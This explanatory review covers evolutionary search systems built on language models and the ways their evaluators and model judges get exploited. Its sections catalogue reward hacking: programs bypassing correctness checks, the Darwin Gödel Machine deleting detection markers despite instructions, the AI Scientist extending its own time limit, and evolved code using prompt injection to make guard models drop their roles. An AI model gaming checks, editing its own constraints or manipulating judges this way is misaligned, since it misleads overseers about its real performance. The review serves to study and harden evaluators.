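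Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A system with several judges therefore needs a rule for handling disagreement, or it may rely on the most lenient judge.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

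The study also didn't test the AI Scientist or its tree search. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. A tree search would have kept a record of the abandoned approaches, which might have helped. But a judge would still have had to recognise that an earlier branch was worth retrying, and these agents rarely started again with a fresh copy of the model, even though they could.

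The size of the failure is uncertain. The study covered only two questions, and the graders, who had already chosen their own approaches, knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

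## How much search is run against the judges

Each agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent six days on essentially one line of research. An evolutionary search can try thousands of programs in that time, and each program is another chance to find a real improvement or a flaw in the evaluator. Published figures on the size of these searches are easy to misread because they count different things.

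### Proposals, evaluator runs and inner searches

A model proposal is one language model reply that contains a candidate. An evaluator run is one test of a candidate. Proposals usually outnumber runs because many systems discard some candidates before testing them.

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that resembles AlphaEvolve, discards near copies. It measures how similar each new program is to the ones it already has, and if the similarity exceeds 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical, a language model decides whether the program is different enough to run (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). The system's best-known result, a way to pack 26 circles into a square, took 150 evaluator runs, though the language models probably wrote more proposals than that.

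The third count is the number of objects that an evolved program examines while it runs. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, one program may try millions of constructions, so a thousand proposed programs can try billions. If the programs rate these constructions with the same formula as the evaluator, the search has billions of chances to hit a flaw in that formula.

Inner searches can also use many model queries. In another ShinkaEvolve project, each candidate was a procedure for prompting a small language model to solve 30 math competition problems. A candidate could query the model up to 10 times per problem, and the evaluator ran it on the full set three times. That allows up to 900 queries per candidate, or 67,500 over 75 generations if each generation produced one candidate.

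### Budgets compared

The table includes three more projects. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but without any three rows and three columns whose nine intersections are all ones. The other two systems, ThetaEvolve (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025, in the paper *ThetaEvolve*) and TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*), can also train the language model during the search.

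| System | Model proposals | Evaluator runs or comparisons | Time or cost | Missing from these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Millions | One short function per run | Up to 20 minutes per run on one processor | Total cost |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands; nearly 6,000 programs at Klarna | Full tests only for programs that pass early ones | Seconds to about 100 compute-hours per candidate | Totals for Google's own projects |
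| ShinkaEvolve | More than the evaluator runs | 30 to 150 per task | Up to the cost of training a small language model per run | Rejected proposals; cost in dollars |
| OpenEvolve, grid problem | At least 300 per case | Two grids per program | $15 to $30 per case | Grids tried inside the programs |
| ThetaEvolve | 512 per step, up to 307,200 | Fewer, after checks for unusable replies and copies | Time limits of 70 to 1,150 seconds per run | Share of proposals that the checks removed |
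| TTT-Discover | 512 per step, 25,600 in total | Up to 25,600 | About $500 for the language model | Cost of the evaluator runs |
| Co-Scientist | Up to thousands of research directions | Pairwise matches | One answer, or usually three to five turns of debate, per match | Number of matches; cost |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 4 to 32 experiments in the last two stages of one test | One run per experiment, plus model verdicts | Within an hour or two per experiment | Experiments in earlier stages |

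Proposals cost little in the two projects with dollar figures. TTT-Discover's $500 pays for 25,600 replies, about 2 cents each. The grid searches cost at most about 10 cents per iteration, and 100 iterations took around ten minutes.

Running the evaluator can take far more compute. Georgiev and colleagues note that when every evaluation has the same time limit, total processor time grows in proportion to the number of model calls. Google DeepMind gave some search programs 1,000 seconds each, so a thousand of them would need about 278 processor-hours. At 100 compute-hours per candidate, a thousand candidates would need 100,000 compute-hours. Evaluations that need a lot of compute therefore limit how many candidates a search can test against its judge. ShinkaEvolve ran only 30 iterations on a problem where each evaluation trained a language model with 556 million parameters.

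Google DeepMind's charts of AlphaEvolve's progress show only the percentage of the computing budget used, so readers can't tell from them how many programs the search needed.

### What more search buys

Georgiev and colleagues tested how the number of parallel threads affected AlphaEvolve's work on a mathematical inequality. They averaged 100 runs with two threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty. The results were noisy, but the runs with twenty threads consistently beat the best published bound much sooner than those with two. The twenty-thread runs also made more language-model calls before beating it, because doubling the threads roughly doubles the rate of calls. Getting the same result sooner therefore costs more and gives the evaluator more candidates to score.

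Saving money can have a similar effect. On the same inequality, the researchers compared 50 runs using a cheap model with 20 using an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still the most economical way to beat the published bound, at a total model cost of a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so more attempts couldn't fully make up for a weaker model.

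The benefit of a longer search also depends on how many old programs it keeps. Wang and colleagues compared a database of 70 programs with one of 10,000. The search with the small database progressed faster over about the first 20,000 programs because it returned to its best programs more often. After that it improved very little, while the large database continued to supply different starting points.

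A search can also favour its leaders more or less strongly. One of ShinkaEvolve's methods ranks programs by score and chooses a parent with probability proportional to 1/*r*^α, where *r* is the program's rank. With four programs, the leader has a 48% chance of becoming the parent at α = 1 and a 70% chance at α = 2. At α = 0 every program has the same chance, and as α grows the search approaches hill-climbing, in which the leader is always the parent.

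Lange and colleagues found that hill-climbing on circle packing started fast but soon stalled. A method that favoured high-scoring programs but gave less weight to those with many descendants improved for longer. Starting from the initial program every time did worst.

The scoring rule can add to this pressure. Bhan and colleagues doubled a grid's score if it matched the search's record and quadrupled it if it beat the record. With a record of 116 ones, a valid grid with 115 would score 115, while one with 117 would score 468. This rule strongly favors building on small advances, but it would give the same bonus to a grid that got two extra ones through an error in the validity check.

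### How far selection moves the result

The simplest search to analyse draws *n* independent candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection makes high-scoring candidates more likely than they were under the model alone. A standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For the best of *n* draws it is

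D = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

where log is the natural logarithm. To derive this, let *u* be the share of the model's candidates that score below a given one. For a random candidate, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *n* *u*^(*n*−1), and the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. The divergence is the average of log(*n* *u*^(*n*−1)), which is log *n* + (*n* − 1)(−1/*n*).

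The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. It gives 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. Each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3, so the effect of selection grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

The divergence measures how far selection moves the result, but not whether the result is good. To estimate its quality, suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

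The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of candidates. The last column covers a different risk, that a candidate exploits a flaw by chance. If each of *n* independent candidates has probability *p* = 0.001 of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Candidates | Divergence | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Chance of meeting the flaw |
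|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | Over 99.9% |

If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, more search still helps. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score overstates its true quality by more and more, but that quality also rises, although going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only 0.4. Halving the standard deviation of the errors would raise the true quality of the winner among 1,000 candidates to about 2.9, and about 80% of its score would reflect quality rather than error.

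Error here means any difference between the score and what the user wants. Repeating a noisy measurement reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to a test missing from the evaluator.

### When large errors are more common

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare, which is often unrealistic for software. A timing bug, for example, could make a program appear a thousand times faster than it is.

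A longer search can produce a higher score and a worse result. Suppose the evaluator measures true value exactly, except that one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug and gets a score that no candidate can reach without it. Suppose also that the candidates that trigger the bug are no better or worse than average. With 100 candidates, the search probably avoids the bug, and the winner is worth 2.3 on average. With 1,000, a candidate that triggers the bug wins 63% of the time, and the average falls to 1.2. With 10,000, the average is practically zero, about the same as picking a candidate at random.

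Much the same happens when errors can be any size and large ones are relatively common, which statisticians call a heavy tail. If the true value doesn't also have a heavy tail and is independent of the error, an extremely high score is almost always due to error. As the search grows, the winner's true value eventually falls back towards the average, which is a severe form of Goodhart's law.

How quickly this happens depends on how often the model writes candidates that exploit the flaw and how much those candidates gain from it. Users rarely know either value before a run, so they can't use these formulas to calculate a safe number of candidates.

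### Why evolution differs from independent draws

In an evolutionary search, candidates descend from earlier winners. Suppose a search makes 100 variants of a program, keeps the best, and repeats the process from each new winner for a total of five rounds and 500 candidates. The best of 500 independent draws has a divergence of 5.2, but five successive choices among 100 can add up to a divergence of 18. Reaching a divergence of 18 with independent draws would take about 190 million candidates.

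This case is idealised, since real searches keep many parents and some rounds bring no improvement. But a few steps can be enough. In the recordings by Pelleriti and colleagues, the winning mathematical programs were a median of six steps from the starting code. Wang and colleagues also found that training a model helped much less when every attempt began from the initial program. They argue that a model is very unlikely to write an advanced program in one go, but can reach it through small improvements.

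Small steps can lead to an exploit in the same way. If a program gains a little by slightly bending a rule, its descendants can bend it further. The chance of producing an exploit then rises during the run instead of staying at one in a thousand.

Once an evolutionary search finds an exploit, later programs can also inherit it. By the time anyone notices, most of the leading programs may depend on the exploit, and removing them would discard much of the run's later work. If 1,000 candidates were generated independently, a one-in-a-thousand exploit would appear about once, and the user could delete that candidate and take the runner-up.

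Descent can also make a search less likely to find the flaw. If most of a thousand candidates are minor variations on one program that doesn't exploit the flaw, they are less varied than a thousand independent candidates, and the search may never produce one that does. The 63% in the table could therefore be too high or too low for an evolutionary search of the same size.

### Training the model on the score

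When ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train the model with reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score affects both which programs the search builds on and how the model writes the next ones.

ThetaEvolve samples 32 parent programs at each step and has the model write 16 replies to each. It trains the model on the resulting scores, with small penalties for replies that contain no usable edit or produce an invalid solution. It also penalises any program that matches one already in its database, because the model could otherwise earn a high score by repeating the best program it had seen.

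Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing, where the best known total for the circles' radii is about 2.636. Runs with training reached an average of 2.35 after 200 steps, compared with 2.10 after 600 steps without training. However, another of their tables lists both results at 307,200 programs, which would be 600 steps each. New searches that started with the trained model progressed faster than those that started with the original model, even on other problems.

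TTT-Discover favours the best attempt even more strongly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues want a single record-breaking result and don't mind if most attempts fail. They give an attempt with reward *R* a training weight proportional to e^(β*R*). If three attempts earn a reward of 1 and a fourth earns 2, the fourth gets 48% of the total weight when β is 1 and 87% when β is 3. They adjust β during training by limiting a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in the formula above.

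The method for choosing starting points also favours extremes, because it rates each earlier solution by the best result that came from it, while older methods use the average. If a solution leads to 63 poor attempts and one outstanding one, its average barely changes but its rating rises sharply. This is sensible when the outstanding score is real, but if the score comes from a flaw in the evaluator, the search still returns to that solution and the training makes similar attempts more likely.

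Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared three methods with the same model and budget of 25,600 attempts. The first problem in the table, posed by Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of equal size so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. The next two are inequalities about how a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself.

| Problem | Best of 25,600 independent attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
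|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |

Training gave the best result on all three problems. Independent attempts did surprisingly well on the first, beating both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve's earlier 0.380924. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve because its prompts grew so long that many replies reached the model's length limit before they were complete.

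*Evolving in Thought Space (2026)* describes Guidance-TTT, an alternative that takes less compute. It trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, not the much larger model that writes the solutions.

In ordinary evolutionary search, the model learns nothing from a faulty evaluator. Training removes this advantage, so after a faulty run the owner has to discard the updated weights as well as the programs. Reusing the trained model would be especially risky. Wang and colleagues found that a trained model's skill at improving programs carried over to other problems, and a habit of exploiting the evaluator could presumably carry over too.

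### True quality as the search grows

When a mathematical construction is itself proof of its score, a higher score means a better construction, provided the evaluator is correct. With Wang and colleagues' small model, OpenEvolve's average circle-packing score rose from 1.10 after 512 programs to 2.13 after 307,200, which is 600 times as many, but it was still well short of the best known packing.

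Bhan and colleagues' grid searches included seven cases with known answers. OpenEvolve found the best possible grid in four and fell short in the other three. The researchers continued each search until it matched the known upper limit or a full round of 100 iterations brought no improvement. A stalled score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the best answer.

For other kinds of problem, researchers need a separate test, and they usually apply it only to the final winner. Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve for 50 generations on ten programming contests, starting from strong existing programs and selecting on public test cases. On private cases, the final programs scored about 2.3% higher on average than the starting ones. This shows that some of the gain was real, but not when it came during the run or whether a longer run would have reversed it.

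Running a kernel on hardware that wasn't used in training can also serve as a test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained TTT-Discover to speed up a kernel using timings from Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. On an older processor, the A100, its best kernel took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry, so the gain carried over.

Their other kernel project was less successful. The researchers couldn't get enough of the processors the competition used, so they trained on another type, then used three machines with the right processor to choose among the finished kernels. A different kernel came first on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human entry. With differences this small, choosing the winner on a single machine would have been partly luck.

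A better study would save the leading candidate after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations and test all three on fresh data. Their true values would keep rising in the normal example above, but would rise and then fall in the example with the bug. Experiments with Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist varied the length of the search, but measured the results with the systems' own judges, which can't distinguish between these cases.

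### How often people run these searches

Most publicly available figures on the amount of search cover individual projects. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and ran it 170 times on one inequality just to compare thread counts. Bhan and colleagues ran at least 300 search iterations for each of 51 grid sizes, or more than 15,000 in total.

The number of runs matters because people select among runs as well as within them. If a team runs the same search 100 times and reports the best result, the winner has outscored the candidates from all 100 runs. Wang and colleagues report both the average and the best of three runs for most of their results, which shows the effect of selecting among runs.

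Commercial use is harder to measure, because the public figures on search length come from a few AlphaEvolve customers with good results. If each candidate independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, a search of 200 candidates, about the length of Coolblue's, would have an 18% chance of including at least one exploit. For 6,000 candidates, about the length of Klarna's search, the chance would be 99.8%. The testimonials don't include how many searches customers started or abandoned, or how often a winning program failed when they tried to use it.

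## Where program evaluators have been exploited

The one-in-a-thousand chance in these calculations is an assumption, but researchers have described many individual exploits in enough detail to show what went wrong. In some, the evaluator checked a condition only roughly or not at all. In others, it tested too few inputs, or the candidate's code changed the measurement.

### Conditions checked only approximately

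Many mathematical problems require a function that meets a condition everywhere, such as never being negative. A program cannot test infinitely many points one by one, so evaluators often test only a finite set. Georgiev and colleagues call such an evaluator a leaky verifier and identify it as one cause of the cheating they saw in AlphaEvolve's runs.

Suppose an evaluator checks a function for negative values at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function 0.01 − sin²(10π*x*) equals 0.01 at all eleven points, so it passes, although it is negative over about 94% of the interval. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points would catch this function but not 0.01 − sin²(1000π*x*).

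The clearest real case involves an inequality, the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried in the project. The task is to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score is the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Earlier work had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

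AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. For example, suppose the estimate misses half the area under a function because that area lies between the sampled points. The score divides by the area squared, so it comes out four times too high, and a mediocre function with a true score of 0.3 appears to score 1.2.

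Scores above the proven limit of 0.411 were easy to recognise as false, but a smaller error that raised a function's score from 0.36 to 0.39 would have looked like a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues didn't rerun the problem, but they suggest repairing it by restricting AlphaEvolve's search to bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The evaluator can calculate the integrals of these functions exactly from a list of heights, so the search can't exploit gaps between sampled points. The same restriction had worked well on related inequalities, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

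An approximate check can be safe if a proof shows that the approximate solution can be made exact. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Because of rounding errors, the evaluator could show only that the total overlap was tiny. Georgiev and colleagues then proved that an arrangement with so little overlap, below about 10⁻²⁰, can be turned into one with no overlap.

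### Conditions left out

A language model keeps a record of every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. For long prompts, this record, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. The evaluator scored each policy by how well a model did on long-text tasks with the reduced cache.

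In one run, an edit removed the short piece of code that cut the list of tokens down to the permitted number. The program then kept every token and scored artificially high because the model had its full cache. At the study's strictest setting, a policy may keep only 12% of the cache, or about 490 tokens from a 4,096-token prompt, so keeping everything is a large advantage.

Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the rules for a valid output. A policy that picks individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. The evaluator treats any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

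The rule is looser for policies that keep whole blocks of neighbouring tokens, because rounding to whole blocks changes the number of tokens kept. It still excludes duplicates and impossible positions, but the policy's own block selector determines how many tokens to keep. As the paper describes the rule, a selector that kept every block could apparently still pass. An upper limit on the number of tokens would prevent this.

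In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third open-source system, GEPA, on ten problems in computer systems. One problem was balancing the load in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. Popular experts need several copies, and the program decides how many to make and which graphics processor holds each copy.

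The evaluator measured balance by dividing the average load per processor by the highest load. If four processors handle 100, 60, 30 and 10 tokens, the average is 50 and the balance is 0.5. One evolved program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Ignoring most of the work made the loads easy to even out, but a model without those experts could not work as designed.

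Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The best valid program only matched the balance of existing methods, but it rearranged the experts in 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for a company's unpublished program.

The same study included a program for copying data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The language model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the routes. When Cheng and colleagues let it rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that cut the apparent cost by 90% by failing to send some of the data. The valid programs did not improve on the published method, so judged by score alone, the invalid program would have been the best result on the task. Confining edits to the route function prevents this particular exploit, and checking that all the data arrives would also prevent it.

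### Inputs outside the tests

A program can also score well by doing the intended task properly only on the inputs that the evaluator tries. AlphaEvolve's tiling program was optimal on grids whose side length is a perfect square but unreliable on others. Only the perfect-square sizes counted towards its score, and they make up just 44 of the 2,022 sizes from 4 to 2025.

The program's score was accurate, since its layouts for those 44 sizes use the fewest tiles. But it would be wrong to claim that the program works for every size. Adding other sizes to the evaluator would immediately show that it doesn't, though it would also make the search harder.

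Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in scheduling. Cloud companies sell spare machines at a discount but can take them back at any time, and the task was to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. When the evaluator used only one pattern of machine availability, the evolved schedules did worse on other patterns. Evaluating on more varied patterns reduced the problem.

The amount of detail in the feedback also mattered. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the language model received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. A model given the details of every test can write rules specific to those tests, even without access to the evaluator's code.

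### Programs that change the measurement

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that a mathematician using AlphaEvolve described a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what the list's length means. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function. But Python's standard length function uses whatever rule the object defines, so the evaluator might count 1,000 items in a candidate's list that contains only three.

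Locking the evaluator's code therefore isn't enough if the evaluator runs code from the candidate. It is safer for the candidate to write its answer as plain numbers, which the evaluator reads and counts in a separate process.

Cheng and colleagues saw a different kind of interference when placing AI models on graphics processors. The program had to stay within the processors' memory limit, which was stated in a variable. The language model deleted this variable when it rewrote the whole file. That should have crashed the program, but the new code caught the error and carried on, so the program ran with no memory limit. The fix was to keep the limit outside the part of the file that the language model can edit.

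In another of their tasks, improving a team of cooperating language models, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing all the work.

Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, is the best-known case because its false results reached the public. The system used evolutionary search to write fast kernels for Nvidia GPUs, and the company claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside programmers who tried the kernels soon found that some of the speedups were not real. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels bypass the correctness check. The company then strengthened its tests and said it would revise the paper.

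The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Its developers, at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, wanted to stop it from falsely claiming to have used tools, so they added markers to the tool output that let code detect these claims. One version of the agent removed the markers, despite an instruction not to, and the detector then reported success. The developers noticed this in the record of the agent's changes, but detection code is safer where the agent can't edit it.

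The first AI Scientist's attempts to extend its own time limit are only loosely related to these cases, because they did not raise a score and the limit was meant to control running time, not measure quality. But they had the same cause, which was that the language model could edit the code meant to constrain it. Enforcing the limit from outside the experiment would prevent this.

### Simulators and physical measurements

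An evaluator that runs a simulator can give a false result even if its scoring code is correct, because a candidate may exploit a difference between the simulator and the real system. This happened in Google's work on processor caches, where an apparent winner relied on a flaw in the simulator.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, including several from before language models wrote candidates. In one, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then evolved a player to score well in the imitation. The player learned to move so that the monsters never fired. Its high score came from errors in the imitation, and such a player would fail in the real game.

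Testing on real hardware doesn't prevent exploitation if the measurement is weak. Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. Their scoring function sampled the output for two milliseconds and also rewarded amplifying noise. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was unstable. The circuit had become a radio receiver, picking up waves from nearby computers that stayed steady just long enough for the test.

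A team working with *StarCraft II* watched its games and found that scores were rising because players left the area the learning system controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

Dharna and colleagues also describe an exploit that earlier methods had missed. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, the task was to reach a character called the Oracle on a deep level, but the scoring code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. An agent trained with help from a language model learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters appear as random characters. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The agent appeared to succeed 40% of the time, and the researchers found the reason when they examined its play.

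This last case matters for anyone reusing an old evaluator with a new model, since the evaluator may have gone years without a known exploit only because earlier searches were too weak to find one.

### Gains that shrank on test data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both an exploit and a disappointing result on test data, which makes it useful for telling the two apart. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity as its input. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

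The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe design, and it generated and evaluated about 2,500 alternatives. Each design's score was its weighted error rate on validation data, which was set aside to guide the choice of design. The researchers then measured two of the best designs on separate test data.

| Error on test data | Starting design | Design from early in the run | Design from the end |
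|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The overall improvement was real. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best performance the researchers considered possible. The final design performed about as well as the best human design.

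But the gain was smaller than the validation scores had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attributed this to noise. A probe's training starts from random numbers, and the same design does better from some starting points than others. A search that trains each design only once will therefore partly select for lucky starts. The researchers reduced this effect by training each candidate from several starting points.

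Noise can also make a search discard good candidates. Cheng and colleagues found that GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals in a network simulation with randomised start times. They recommend scoring each candidate several times and taking the median.

Noise may not explain everything in the probe study. The test data deliberately differed from the validation data, so some loss was likely even without lucky starts. The search score also left out harmless long prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the final design did worse than the starting one on both. It did better on some other tests, such as attacks disguised as stories, and each figure comes from a single trained probe, so chance may account for part of the pattern. Still, one would expect this pattern if raising the score reduced performance that the score didn't measure.

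The exploit occurred in a related project, in which the team used AlphaEvolve to generate test attacks on a model's safeguards. The metric counted a missing response as a successful attack, and in early runs some of the highest-scoring prompts simply caused the server to fail. The researchers mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failed attack.

The two problems need different fixes. A lucky or overfitted probe does detect attacks, but less well than its score suggests, and testing it on fresh data would measure the gap. The prompts that crashed the server did not get past the safeguards, yet they would have kept scoring high on fresh examples until someone changed the metric. The cache program that kept every token would also have passed a test on new prompts. An exploit can therefore score high again on a held-out evaluation that uses the same faulty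 scoring code.

### How common exploits are

The AlphaEvolve white paper claims that automatic evaluation lets the system avoid incorrect suggestions. This seems to conflict with *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which calls exploits a frequent failure pattern and "notoriously hard to foresee". Those words come from the Google DeepMind researchers who ran the study, not from the 11 mathematicians who took part. Three of the researchers, Novikov, Vũ and Wagner, also worked on the white paper.

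One of the mathematicians said that closing the loopholes takes a lot of effort. Another said that runs that seemed to be going well often turned out to involve cheating. This happened even though a language model had checked each experiment for known kinds of exploit before it started.

Both claims can be true. The white paper's claim holds for errors that the evaluator can detect, which are probably most of a language model's mistakes. But an exploit raises the score, so the search selects it. The interview study is therefore the better guide for deciding whether to trust a winning program.

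None of the studies counts exploits per run or per candidate:

| Source | What it covers | What it reports about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* | 11 mathematicians, over 2,300 experiments | Exploits were common; no count |
| Georgiev and colleagues | 67 mathematical problems | On one problem, the search always reached an exploit eventually |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 computer-systems problems | Exploits in four of the 10 |
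| Kramár and colleagues | Probe designs and test attacks | Surprising failures were common; no count |
| Poudel and colleagues | Cache policies | An account of one exploit |
| Dharna and colleagues | 26 selected accounts | No rate, because the authors chose striking cases |

The closest figure to a rate is four problems out of ten, but it doesn't show how many runs on each problem produced an exploit. Cheng and colleagues also report that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files, again without figures. The study of mathematicians could probably provide a better number, because the researchers logged the set-up and candidates of every experiment, but someone would have to go through the logs and decide which high scores were false.

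The available evidence supports calling exploits "frequent" while users develop an evaluator, but there is less evidence on how often exploits survive to the end. The mathematicians often began with short runs and corrected the set-up before starting runs lasting several days, so they would have removed many exploits early.

None of these accounts describes an exploit that reached production. The AI CUDA Engineer came closest, because outsiders found its false speed-ups only after they were published. The probe study informed safeguards that Google now uses in Gemini, but its exploit affected the search for test attacks, not the probes. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can report only the exploits they have noticed. A faulty program that crashes or loses data would probably attract attention soon after release, but one that is a little worse than its score suggests could run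 for years.

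## Where language-model judges have been exploited

When a language model helps with scoring, a candidate can raise its score through wording alone. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in two experiments in which AlphaEvolve's programs could question cheap language models at run time. Code, not the models, counted each program's winnings, but the winnings depended on the models' answers.

### The oracle

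In the first experiment, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions, which ranged from straight lines to very complicated formulas. Each correct answer earned 1,000 units of play money, and the game ended after five wrong ones. The program could pay 1 unit for the function's value at a point, or 10 units to question an oracle, a language model that knew the function. Also for 10 units, it could consult a second model that didn't know the function and run any code that model wrote.

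As intended, the early programs asked the oracle whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, collected some values, and had the second model write code to find a formula that fitted. Georgiev and colleagues had told the oracle to answer only simple questions and never to reveal the whole function. But the search found a way of phrasing questions that sometimes led the oracle to repeat the formula. When this worked, the program lost 10 units for the question and gained 1,000, so the best programs were soon those that got the formula from the oracle fastest.

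The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions to keep programs from overfitting to one type. This took hundreds of model calls per program, so they could afford only very cheap models, which were less reliable at following instructions and made the evaluator easier to exploit.

To keep formulas out of the oracle's answers, the researchers restricted it to "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". Its answers were often wrong on harder functions. The programs still did better than ones with no access to language models, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

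### The three guards

The second experiment was a logic puzzle. Three doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the guards are an angel, a devil and a gatekeeper. The angel always tells the truth and the devil always lies. The gatekeeper tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. Without knowing which guard is which, a program may ask two yes/no questions and then opens a door. Georgiev and colleagues ran each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and averaged its winnings. Opening a door at random would win $70 on average.

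AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes. The program asks the guard, "Would you say yes if I asked whether the $110 is behind this door?" The devil would lie about his own lie, so his answer is true. The gatekeeper either tells the truth twice or lies twice, with the same result. Asking about two of the doors in this way always locates the $110.

Yet the strategy won only $83 on average, because the cheap models often answered the nested question wrongly. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. By then, comments in the evolved code identified the guards as the bottleneck and proposed prompt injection, which means putting instructions to a language model in text that it should respond to but not obey. Later programs dropped the nested question and pressed the models to abandon their roles and answer truthfully. Their average rose from $96 to the maximum of $110.

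The logic was already perfect at $83, so the missing $27 was due entirely to the models' weakness. Clearer questions recovered $11, and would have worked even with guards who followed the rules. The other $16 came from manipulation, which worked only because the guards didn't follow them.

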